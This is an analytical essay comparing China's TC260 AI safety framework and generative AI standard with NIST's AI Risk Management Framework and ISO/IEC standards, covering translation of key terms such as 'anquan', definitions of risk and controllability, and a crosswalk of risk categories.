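# Convergence between China's TC260 AI safety standards and Western AI risk frameworks

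## The documents compared and what convergence would mean

AI risk frameworks are documents that help organisations find, judge and reduce the harm their AI systems might do. In China the main author is TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity), which drafts its texts with state institutes, universities and companies. In the United States it is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes guidance and does not regulate AI companies. Two international standards organisations in Geneva, ISO and IEC, write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42.

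Parts of these documents look alike, but how much the similarity matters depends first on what kind of document each one is. Advice for companies, a standard for auditors and criteria for a regulator can use much of the same vocabulary for very different purposes.

| Document | Author | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework (the TC260 framework) | TC260 | Version 1.0, September 2024; 2.0, September 2025; 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance, not binding |
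| Basic security requirements for generative AI services | TC260 | Technical document TC260-003, February 2024; national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025 | Recommended national standard that supports a compulsory procedure |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) | NIST | January 2023 | Voluntary guidance |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | NIST | July 2024 | Voluntary guidance, applying the AI RMF to twelve risks of generative AI |
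| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | December 2023 | Voluntary international standard, open to certification |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | SC 42 | February 2023 | International guidance, no certification |

GB stands for *guobiao*, Chinese for "national standard". A plain GB standard is mandatory. The T in GB/T comes from *tuijian*, "recommended".

### TC260 and the Chinese texts

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which is in charge of national standards, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guides its work on AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and places TC260 directly under it. That fairly describes who steers the AI work, though a TC260 text still needs the Standardization Administration to become a national standard. NIST has no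 comparable regulator guiding its work.

TC260's broadest text is the AI Safety Governance Framework ("safety" here translates *anquan*, which also covers security). The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal of 2023, and to build consensus among governments, companies and research institutes, according to the copy circulated by SESEC, a European standards office in China, as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, kept the overall structure and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national Cybersecurity Week. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology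 centre were among the bodies that helped to draft it, according to the state news agency's report, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sets out principles, a classification of risks, technical countermeasures and government measures, then gives separate guidelines for model developers, for those who build and deploy applications, for those who run them and for users. Three appendices cover risk grading, the management of AI agents and the principles of trustworthy AI. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state radio's website 央广网, describes a conventional division of labour in which government departments improve the rules and standards and monitor the field, while companies build safety requirements into every stage of a product from design to retirement.

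None of this is law. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the framework to a ruler in a state television interview carried by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that it compels nobody, but that a supervisor can measure a company against it, so a company does well to measure itself first. This is a scholar's interpretation, not a rule of procedure. Still, the framework differs from voluntary guidance in the American sense because the agency that guided the drafting also supervises the companies.

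Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of TC260's framework was not mostly diplomacy, even though TC260 publishes an official English text alongside the Chinese one, because TC260 had released it at a domestic event the week before the UN General Assembly and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 appeared at the same domestic event a year later. If they are right, the framework is decent evidence of what Chinese officials and experts intend to do at home, which makes it worth comparing with NIST's text.

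TC260 usually turns a framework into rules by first planning the standards needed to apply it. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it issued a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that mapped the existing and future standards needed to put the framework into practice. By October 2025 some of those standards, on the labelling of AI-generated content, were finished and in force. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Regulators use the finished standards when they supervise companies. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that trade bodies can also bring users and security vendors together to write association standards, some of which might later become industry or national ones.

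Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States will turn NIST's. The record so far supports them on speed, but it is short, and labelling was an easy place to start because the CAC wanted labels anyway.

TC260's other text, the basic security requirements for generative AI services, began as a technical document in February 2024, seven months before the first framework. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The preface names 35 drafting organisations, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A technical document ranks below a national standard. TC260's draft guide on the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026),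 describes the committee's practice guides as technical documents that its secretariat organises and publishes to spread knowledge of standards and give practical direction. The February 2024 document was meant to inform a national standard, and did so in 2025.

That standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the closest to a binding rule among the documents in the table. It covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, and an appendix gives methods for assessing a service. It is aimed mainly at services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society, which in practice include chatbots open to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, a binding regulation of August 2023, require providers of such services to carry out a safety assessment and file with the regulator. According to its introduction, the standard supports that filing work. Although the standard is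 only recommended, a provider that wants its filing accepted has a strong reason to follow it.

In their note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the translators doubt that the text's stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

### The NIST framework and its unfinished revision

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write an AI risk framework. NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops, took comments on two drafts and published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. Some secondary sources, including Sheehan and Singer, give the year as 2022, when the drafts were circulating. The framework is voluntary and intended for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

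NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four core functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency. To *govern*, the hospital writes policies and decides who is accountable for the system. To *map*, staff record what the chatbot is for, who will use it and whom a mistake would hurt. To *measure*, they test it for problems such as missed heart attacks and keep tracking the results. To *manage*, they rank the risks, spend time and money on the worst, and decide whether to keep the chatbot running, repair it or switch it off. Governing continues at every stage, while the other three functions apply to a particular system at a particular point in its life. NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories but sets no pass mark, so the hospital or a separate law has to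 determine how many missed heart attacks are too many.

The text is due to change. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed the order among its tasks in slides from March 2026, and by the summer it had put a notice above the online text saying that a revision was in progress. NIST's own page lists neither the version 1.1 nor the draft 2.0 that some vendors' blogs mention. As of early December 2026, NIST has published no revision, and version 1.0 remains current.

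NIST has kept adding to the framework in the meantime. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a counterpart to the Generative AI Profile, aimed at critical infrastructure operators. The deletions the White House ordered could leave the four functions unchanged, but they would affect what NIST counts as a risk. Removing references to misinformation would move the American text further from the Chinese ones, where false content is a continuing concern.

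On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not rewrite older documents, as the privacy lawyer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has had a new heading since the order, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed under it keeps its old name. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", which are the same systems the framework calls AI. Anyone who compared the two countries' documents by searching for shared terms would now find differences unrelated to risk.

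### ISO, IEC and the trouble with "Western"

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should run a management system for AI, meaning the standing policies, duties and checks that govern its AI work. It follows the plan-do-check-act cycle used in older ISO standards on quality and information security. The hospital with the triage chatbot would plan by defining the scope of its system, setting objectives, assessing the risks and the effects on patients, and choosing controls. It would then put the controls into operation and check them through monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by senior management. Finally, it would correct whatever had failed and repeat the cycle.

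An outside auditor can certify that the hospital does all this. The certificate covers the management system, not the chatbot, so a certified hospital can still have a poor chatbot. By contrast, TC260's requirements for generative AI services apply to the service itself, including its training data and its answers.

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on AI risk and does not come with certification. It adapts the general steps of ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, which are to identify, analyse, evaluate, treat and monitor risks.

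The label "Western" fits ISO and IEC poorly, although these two standards are often grouped with NIST's under it. NIST is an American agency acting on instructions from Congress and the White House, whereas the members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies. Each participating member of SC 42 has one vote on a draft, and China's member is the Standardization Administration, the agency to which TC260 belongs. The United States does have influence, since the American National Standards Institute runs the subcommittee's secretariat. But because China had a vote on ISO/IEC 42001, a Chinese text that resembles it is weaker evidence of China drawing closer to the West than one that resembles NIST's framework would be.

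The American text draws partly on international sources. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI terms, and has committed to keep aligning its guidance with international standards. So if TC260 and NIST use a term in the same way, both may have taken it from SC 42.

### Five steps of convergence

People who compare frameworks often use a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one document to those of another. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law in Washington, built theirs on the four NIST functions and found significant similarities in how the frameworks approach risk. They name three operational frameworks, ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and Singapore's AI Verify, none of which is Chinese. They distinguish these from broad statements of governance such as the Bletchley Declaration,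 which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at a British summit in 2023. The TC260 framework would not fit neatly into either group because it has one chapter on what governments should do and another on what developers should do.

A crosswalk is good at showing that two documents have a row in common. It is much less good at showing what happens in that row. "Convergence" can therefore mean at least five things, which ask for progressively more agreement:

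1. *The same words.* Both sides use terms such as "safety", "risk" or "trustworthy" and mean the same by them.
2. *The same risks.* Both name the same harms as ones that a developer has to deal with.
3. *The same management process.* An organisation on either side goes through comparable stages, with someone responsible at each, and could run one system for both.
4. *The same tests.* Both examine an AI system by methods similar enough that a laboratory's report for one would be of use to the other.
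5. *The same limits.* Both draw the line in the same place, so that a system which passes in Beijing would pass in Washington, if Washington had a line.

Suppose two cities both regulate noise from nightclubs and roadworks, and both require club owners to write a noise plan and review it every year. A crosswalk of their bylaws would show many matches. But the first city measures the average sound level over a night at the club's front door, while the second measures the loudest minute at the nearest bedroom window. A club that is quiet until a very loud finale at two in the morning can pass in the first city and fail in the second. Even if both cities put their meters at the bedroom window, their limits could still differ, with one allowing 45 decibels and the other 55.

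Agreement on one step is therefore no evidence of agreement on the next, and documents can agree on a later step without agreeing on an earlier one. The two cities could share a meter and a limit even if one called the matter "noise" and the other "nuisance", much as NIST now writes "SI" for what it used to call AI. Because the documents are in Chinese and English, the comparison has to check for different words that describe the same tests as carefully as for the same words that describe different tests.

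Each step also benefits a company differently. Shared words and risks save it some translation and arguments. A shared process lets it keep one set of policies and records. Only shared tests would spare it from testing the same product twice, and shared limits would let it sell the same version in both places.

The documents' differing legal status can mislead a comparison at the last two steps. A framework such as NIST's will contain few limits because it is voluntary, whatever Americans think about the risks. If GB/T 45654-2025 gives a number where the AI RMF gives none, this may reflect the difference between a standard for regulators to apply and a piece of advice, more than a difference between China and the United States. The fairest comparisons are between the TC260 framework and the NIST AI RMF, which are both broad guidance, and between TC260's generative AI requirements and the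 Generative AI Profile, which cover the same technology. In the second pair, only the TC260 requirements support a compulsory filing.

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF dates from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework dates from September 2026, when AI agents were already booking, buying and writing software for people. A risk that appears in the Chinese text but not the American one may have emerged between those dates.

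Convergence in the literal sense also requires change. Since NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024, TC260 has written three versions of its framework, while NIST's core text has not changed. If the Chinese and American frameworks have drawn closer since then, it is mainly because of TC260's revisions.

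## Safety, security and risk: what the words mean in Chinese and English

Convergence starts with shared words, but the most important one, *anquan* (安全), can mean either "safety" or "security", and English speakers have to choose between them. The Chinese word covers protection from accidents and attackers, as well as the security of the state and the stability of society. A Chinese official can therefore raise *anquan* concerns about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, one whose model has been stolen, or one that criticises the Communist Party.

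### Translating *anquan*

TC260's own English title for GB/T 45654-2025 is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The American translators changed "security" to "safety". CSET explains in a note that the standard mainly covers preventing accidents and unforeseen problems (safety) rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage (security).

That is a reasonable choice, but no translator could stick to it throughout. The standard also tells providers to audit their code for vulnerabilities, where CSET writes "security". The introduction mentions two companion standards, one on labelling data and one on training data. The English version calls one "Safety Specifications" and the other "Security Specifications". An English reader could easily take these for different concerns, although *anquan* covers both words.

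Neither "safety" nor "security" describes the political part of the standard well, because a chatbot that criticises the Party's monopoly on power has not malfunctioned or been hacked. CSET summarised the main purpose of the May 2024 draft as stopping AI systems from generating content the Party finds objectionable, which includes pornography and hate speech as well as political criticism. The draft also used *anquan* in another sense when it told providers to assess whether their supplies of chips and software would continue. That is a serious worry for a Chinese company that depends on American chips, but few English speakers would call it AI safety.

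NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, distinguishes safety from security. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". A secure system keeps out unauthorised users, so that its data stay confidential and intact and the system stays available. The hospital's triage chatbot would be unsafe if it missed a heart attack, and insecure if it let an intruder read patients' records. The third sense of *anquan* is "national security" in English, which NIST does not include among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

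### Risk

ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, according to the notes that the European Union Agency for Railways reprints in its glossary. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI.

NIST adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000 but made it more quantitative. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. When they are bad, NIST treats risk as a function of the size of the harm and its likelihood.

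TC260's generative AI standard does not define "risk" or *anquan*. Neither is among the seven entries in its list of terms, though the definition of one entry, "safety data annotation", uses *anquan*. For other terms, the standard refers providers to GB/T 25069, a general glossary of information security. Readers have to infer the working meaning of *anquan* from how CSET's translation uses the word. An appendix lists 31 "safety risks", and an answer passes if it contains none of them.

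TC260 therefore treats a risk as something a text can contain, whereas NIST treats it as something that might happen. Suppose a chatbot gives one answer that sneers at street cleaners and another that tells a user to mix bleach with ammonia. Each contains a risk on TC260's list, occupational discrimination in the first and danger to health in the second, and each counts as one failure in the sample. A provider using NIST's definition would treat the second answer as a far greater risk because it could kill someone.

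Part of this gap exists because one document is for testers, who need to know whether an answer passes, and the other is for managers, who need to know what to fix first. The TC260 framework, which grades risks, is closer to NIST's idea.

The ISO definition of risk would suit both countries, but only because it does not specify whose objectives are at stake. A Chinese chatbot company needs the regulator's approval to operate, so the possibility that its chatbot will give a forbidden political answer is an uncertainty affecting its objectives, and therefore a risk in ISO's sense. An American company can use the same definition without considering political content.

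### Trustworthy and controllable

"Trustworthy" has the same problem. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee above SC 42, arrived at this wording by collecting definitions from its members and looking for what they had in common. Under this definition, whether a system is trustworthy depends on who the stakeholders are. If a regulator expects a chatbot to avoid certain subjects and can check that it does, the chatbot is trustworthy to that extent.

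NIST describes a trustworthy system as one that does its job correctly and consistently, is safe, withstands attacks and mishaps, and protects privacy. People should be able to find out how it reached a result and who is accountable for it, and its makers should keep harmful bias under control. The other qualities depend on the system doing its job correctly, because a system that gets things wrong cannot be trustworthy, however fair or private it is. NIST expects trade-offs among these qualities, which it leaves people to settle in context.

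Version 2.0 of TC260's framework added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that the list begins with a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. NIST has no separate characteristic called "controllable", but under "safe" it recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour, or to have a person intervene. The two bodies ask for much the same thing under different headings, so a search for "controllable" would miss the overlap.

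*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has had at least two meanings in official use. For years Party leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged from the context that the phrase referred to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. In that sense, a system running on Chinese chips might be controllable even if nobody could switch it off.

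The second meaning of *kekongxing* (controllability) is human control of the machine. An August 2024 glossary by a working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy treats the term as another name for "human control". Under its definition, people must be able to direct, supervise, interrupt and end what an AI system does, and a person must bear final responsibility. The group included military scholars, and much of the glossary concerns weapons, so it is good evidence of how Chinese security experts use the term, but it does not bind TC260.

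ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from SC 42, is looser on one point, because it allows the controller to be "a human or another external agent". If the hospital has a second AI system watch the triage chatbot and stop it when it goes wrong, the chatbot is controllable under the ISO/IEC wording. The Tsinghua wording also requires that a person can step in and that someone answers for the result.

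### The technical vocabulary

Agreement is much closer on engineering terms. China issued its AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, in October 2022, three months after SC 42's equivalent, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989. Four terms show how near the two vocabularies are:

- *Neural network.* GB/T 41867 defines it as one or more layers of neurons joined by links with adjustable weights, and calls it a prominent example of the connectionist approach. ISO/IEC 22989 describes connectionism in compatible terms, as modelling with a network of simple, interconnected units.
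- *Explainability.* The Tsinghua group drew on both standards for a single definition: the system can show people, in a way they understand, how it reached a decision.
- *Data annotation.* In ISO/IEC 22989 this means attaching descriptive information to data without changing the data. TC260's generative AI standard likewise has it as adding tags, categories or attributes to samples, but ties it to the answers a model gives to prompts.
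- *Life cycle.* Chinese and international texts both take an AI system from inception through design, checking, deployment and monitoring to re-evaluation and retirement.

The last match was clearly borrowed. The Tsinghua glossary shows that China's standards institute used SC 42's account of the life cycle in a 2021 white paper, before ISO and IEC had published the finished standard. GB/T 41867 also has its own entries, such as "AI cluster" (a group of processors or servers under unified control), which is not among the general AI terms in ISO/IEC 22989.

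"Autonomy" is less settled. In ISO/IEC's terminology, an autonomous system can change its goal or its intended field of use without outside intervention. A warehouse robot that works unattended for a week, but only ever moves boxes, is not autonomous by that definition. It would be autonomous under another ISO/IEC report, on software testing, which requires only the ability to work for long periods without human intervention. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online table of ISO and IEC definitions, lists both definitions. The Tsinghua group's definition of "autonomous control" is closer to the testing report's, since the system decides how to reach a goal that somebody else has set. The two international definitions differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the Chinese one.

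Engineers in Hangzhou and Seattle are therefore unlikely to misunderstand each other about how a model works, but more likely to do so about whether it is safe.

### Has "AI safety" come to mean the same thing?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the official meaning of *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), "AI safety", has widened. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), an interview with Alex Colville of the China Media Project, he said the Party had used *anquan* in AI mostly to mean ideological security, political stability and control of content. Over the previous year, he said, it had begun to use "AI safety" in a way closer to Western usage, which he tied to potential catastrophes.

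Sheehan's best evidence comes from the Third Plenum, a meeting of Party leaders that sets policy for about five years. A clause in its July 2024 document called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The phrase is vague, so Sheehan looked at its context. It appears in a subsection on public security that deals with disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while content produced by generative AI comes up elsewhere in the document. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public rather than the content chatbots produce.

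Sheehan was cautious in interpreting the decision. An official explainer published with it mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations but none of the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, did call for research into "frontier safety technology".

In July 2025 Colville replied for the China Media Project, naming Sheehan, his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville thinks such readers read their own meaning into a Chinese phrase. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on *rengong zhineng anquan*, which the official English version translates as "AI safety and security". Singer thought the pledge strongly resembled international thinking about catastrophic risk. But ten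 of the 17 companies had also helped to write TC260's generative AI standard, which lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. Colville infers that the signatories probably understood *anquan* the same way in the pledge as in the standard, with political security first.

Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model named some but steered the user towards government initiatives. When Colville asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that it had happened.

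The chatbot test is the weaker part of this case. Sheehan does not doubt that Chinese models carry political restrictions, and few people do. A handful of chatbot answers cannot show what Party leaders meant by a phrase in a plenum decision. The overlap between the pledge and the standard is better evidence because the same companies used the same word in both within months. Even so, a company can mean political content when it writes a filing standard and runaway AI when it signs a pledge, just as an American bank can use "security" to mean both the protection of its vault and a bond it holds.

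Colville's side also has a good answer to the plenum evidence. A clause in a Party decision doesn't bind companies, whereas a model must pass the filing before launch. If the wider meaning mattered, it should have appeared in the working documents. Two months after the plenum, TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework, which Sheehan himself later described in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* as very light on what Americans would call AI safety.

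Since then, the documents have moved closer to Sheehan's reading. Version 2.0, published two months after Colville's article, covered loss of control and weapons in much more detail. Yet Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that political content has been the main driver of China's binding rules, and they expect it to remain so. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that by July 2026 regulators had used information-control tools to label AI content, impose strict rules on companion chatbots and introduce early safeguards for agents. These measures address a wider range of risks, but a teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot is far from the catastrophe Sheehan was writing about in 2024.

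Sheehan is more convincing on whether the meaning of *anquan* has widened, and Colville on which meaning comes first when a product needs approval. Colville's article also raises a problem that better translation would not solve. As the China Media Project points out, the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton lists the use of AI by authoritarian governments to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On that view, some of what TC260 requires in the name of *anquan* is itself a danger that AI safety ought to prevent.

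The English vocabulary has been changing too. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Less than a year earlier, Sheehan had suggested that a Chinese body like the American and British safety institutes would be a strong sign of Beijing's concern. An institute's name is poor evidence of what it does in either language, so the new name alone does not show that the United States is now less concerned, though Sheehan's test might suggest it.

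### A wrong dose and a banned event

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a small child, and the answer is ten times too high. For NIST, this is a failure of accuracy, and of safety because it endangers the child's health. It would also be a failure of security if someone had tampered with the training data to cause the error.

The Chinese standard also treats this error as a risk. The risk list in the May 2024 draft, as translated by CSET, includes danger to another person's physical or mental health and, for medical information services, content grossly inconsistent with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". Chinese and American testers would describe the error differently, but both would want it fixed.

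Suppose a student asks what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and the chatbot describes how soldiers killed protesters. By NIST's definitions nothing has gone wrong, because the answer is accurate, it endangers nobody's health or property, and nobody has broken into the system.

TC260's list includes content that harms the image of the state or undermines social stability. It names no events, but a Chinese provider would have good reason to put this answer in that category, even though the answer is accurate. "Safety" is a misleading translation here because there has been no accident, and "security" is misleading unless the reader understands that it means the security of the state.

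The provider also cannot make the chatbot refuse every question about Chinese history. In CSET's translation, the final standard requires the chatbot to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy information, and to answer all others. The draft required providers to build a set of questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects in acceptable terms, which takes more careful training than refusing to discuss them.

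A Chinese provider could still assess the Tiananmen answer under the NIST AI RMF. Since NIST accepts that the law may influence how much risk an organisation will bear, the provider could record the answer as a serious legal risk and suppress it. But NIST also gives threats to civil liberties as an example of the harm AI systems can do, so the provider would have to record the suppression as a harm too.

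## How each side classifies ordinary AI risks

People can disagree about what "safety" means and still worry about the same faults. Engineers in Hangzhou and Seattle would both want to fix a model that invents court cases or marks down job applicants from one region. The second step of convergence depends on whether TC260 and NIST name the same harms, and the third on whether they guide organisations through comparable work to reduce them.

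### Sorting risks by where they start

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework sorts risks by origin. *Inherent* risks come from defects in the technology, *application* risks come from its use and misuse, and *derivative* risks come from its wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics.

If a hospital's triage chatbot cites a nonexistent clinical guideline, the fault lies in the model, so the risk is inherent. If a receptionist uses the chatbot to diagnose patients, a task it wasn't designed for, the risk comes from the application. If the hospital relies on the chatbot for so long that junior nurses never learn to judge urgency themselves, the risk is derivative.

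TC260's inherent class has 17 items in four groups. The model group covers hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks and behaviour that departs from what people intended. The algorithm group covers poor explainability, bias and weak robustness, meaning that the system performs worse when conditions change or somebody interferes with it. The data group is the largest, with seven items that range from undocumented sources and careless labelling to poisoning and flaws in model-generated data. The fourth group covers chips, computing platforms and software components, and includes a supply-chain item about foreign export controls.

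The item on safety mechanisms describes problems with both closed and open models. With a closed model, the vendor alone designs the safety rules, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anybody can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open, so the item applies to both countries' products.

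The classes overlap. TC260 lists hallucination as an inherent risk and mentions it again under embodied AI (AI that controls a robot or other body), where a hallucinated decision could injure someone. Counting the items two frameworks share would therefore partly measure how often each lists the same risk more than once.

### Three versions in two years

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) had two classes, inherent risks and risks in applications, with 13 items in each. It listed both changes to employment and the danger of uncontrollable AI as "ethical risks" within the application class. TC260 added a third class a year later, although *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, says version 1.0 already had three.

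Version 2.0 of TC260's framework added a class of derivative risks, which according to SESEC covered job replacement, pressure on resources and energy, and threats to education and innovation. TC260 also became more direct about employment. Sheehan and Singer point out that version 1.0 had mentioned work only in a vague sentence about changing views on "employment, fertility, and education", whereas version 2.0 predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour.

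The other large change in version 2.0 was to the safety guidelines, which TC260 reorganized by stage of a system's life cycle instead of by who should act. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described this as a shift from a static list of risks to a method covering the full life cycle. Geopolitechs compared version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

That contrast is too strong. Version 1.0 already had 35 guidelines for developers, service providers and users, while Geopolitechs puts the number in version 2.0 at "over 30". The newsletter cites the ability to return to an earlier version of a model as one example of the new detail, but this was already among the developers' duties in 2024. The later guidelines may well be more specific, but much of the change was in how TC260 arranged them.

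Version 3.0 responded to AI systems that can act. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that models had moved from answering questions to performing tasks, and that an agent's actions in virtual space now affect the real world. TC260 lists four groups of risk for agents: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. It lists another four for embodied AI, covering perception, physical action, contact with people and coordination among machines. For example, a fault in one warehouse robot could spread to others through the system that coordinates them.

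Agents also have their own appendix, which takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. The item on synthetic data had no equivalent in version 1.0.

### How NIST and ISO arrange the same ground

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The system should work correctly and dependably, be safe, resist attacks and recover from them, protect privacy, and treat people fairly. Its makers should be open about it and answer for it, and people should be able to understand how it works and what its results mean.

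These are qualities to aim for, and several of TC260's inherent risks are the lack of these qualities. For example, NIST wants AI to be explainable and fair, while TC260 lists "insufficient explainability" and "algorithmic bias and discrimination" as risks. The difference is mostly in presentation.

NIST's second list, the twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile, consists mostly of harms rather than their causes. In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could sort the twelve into malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society or the wider ecosystem. These groups closely resemble TC260's inherent, application and derivative classes, and NIST published them fourteen months before TC260 added the derivative class. NIST based the grouping partly on an international scientific report on advanced AI, and China was among the countries that nominated advisers for that report.

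None of this proves that TC260 borrowed the idea, because faults, misuse and side effects are a natural way to sort the risks of almost any technology. For cars, these risks include brake failure, drunk driving, and suburbs where residents can't walk to a shop.

The international standards concentrate on causes. An annex to ISO/IEC 23894 lists seven sources of risk, and an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 repeats them. Most have an obvious place in TC260's version 3.0:

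| ISO/IEC risk source | Where TC260 covers similar ground |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | Weak robustness; robots confused by blocked views or sudden changes of light |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Insufficient explainability |
| Level of automation | Risks from agents |
| Machine learning, including its data | The seven data items |
| System hardware | Computing infrastructure |
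| System life cycle | Guidelines for each stage, from development to use |
| Technology readiness | The admission, under hallucination, that theory and technique still await breakthroughs |

ISO/IEC 42001 has another annex with 38 controls, such as policies on AI, records about data and arrangements with suppliers. An organisation must compare its own controls with these and justify any it leaves out. Together, the annexes list possible causes of risk and possible responses, but do not match each cause to a response.

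TC260's framework resembles the ISO/IEC texts more than NIST's list of harms in this respect, but then China had a vote on those texts.

### The twelve NIST risks in TC260's terms

In the crosswalk below, a close match means that both sides describe much the same harm arising in a similar way. A partial match means that only the harm or only the way it arises is similar, or that one side covers noticeably less. Quotations from version 3.0 are translated from the Chinese text and may differ from TC260's own English version.

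| NIST risk | Match | Deciding words or idea in the TC260 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | Close, on the wording of 1.0 | AI makes such weapons easier for "non-experts" to design |
| Confabulation | Close | Output "fabricated from nothing" or straying from its context |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Partial | "Illegal information", which makes the law the test |
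| Data privacy | Close | Sensitive information "hidden in the model's parameters" can leak |
| Environmental impacts | Close, with detail from 2.0 | Effects on "the ecological environment"; pressure on energy, as SESEC reports |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Close | "Unfair or discriminatory" results; synthetic data that lose rare cases |
| Human-AI configuration | Partial | "Emotional dependence and manipulation" by robots that live or work with people |
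| Information integrity | Partial, on the wording of 1.0 | Unlabelled output hides "the authenticity of information" |
| Information security | Close | AI "greatly lowers the technical threshold" for attacks; thieves can take model weights |
| Intellectual property | Partial, on the wording of 1.0 | "IPR-infringing content" in training data, as part of a wider item |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Partial | "Illegal information" again |
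| Value chain and component integration | Close | Components with "defects, vulnerabilities, backdoors" |

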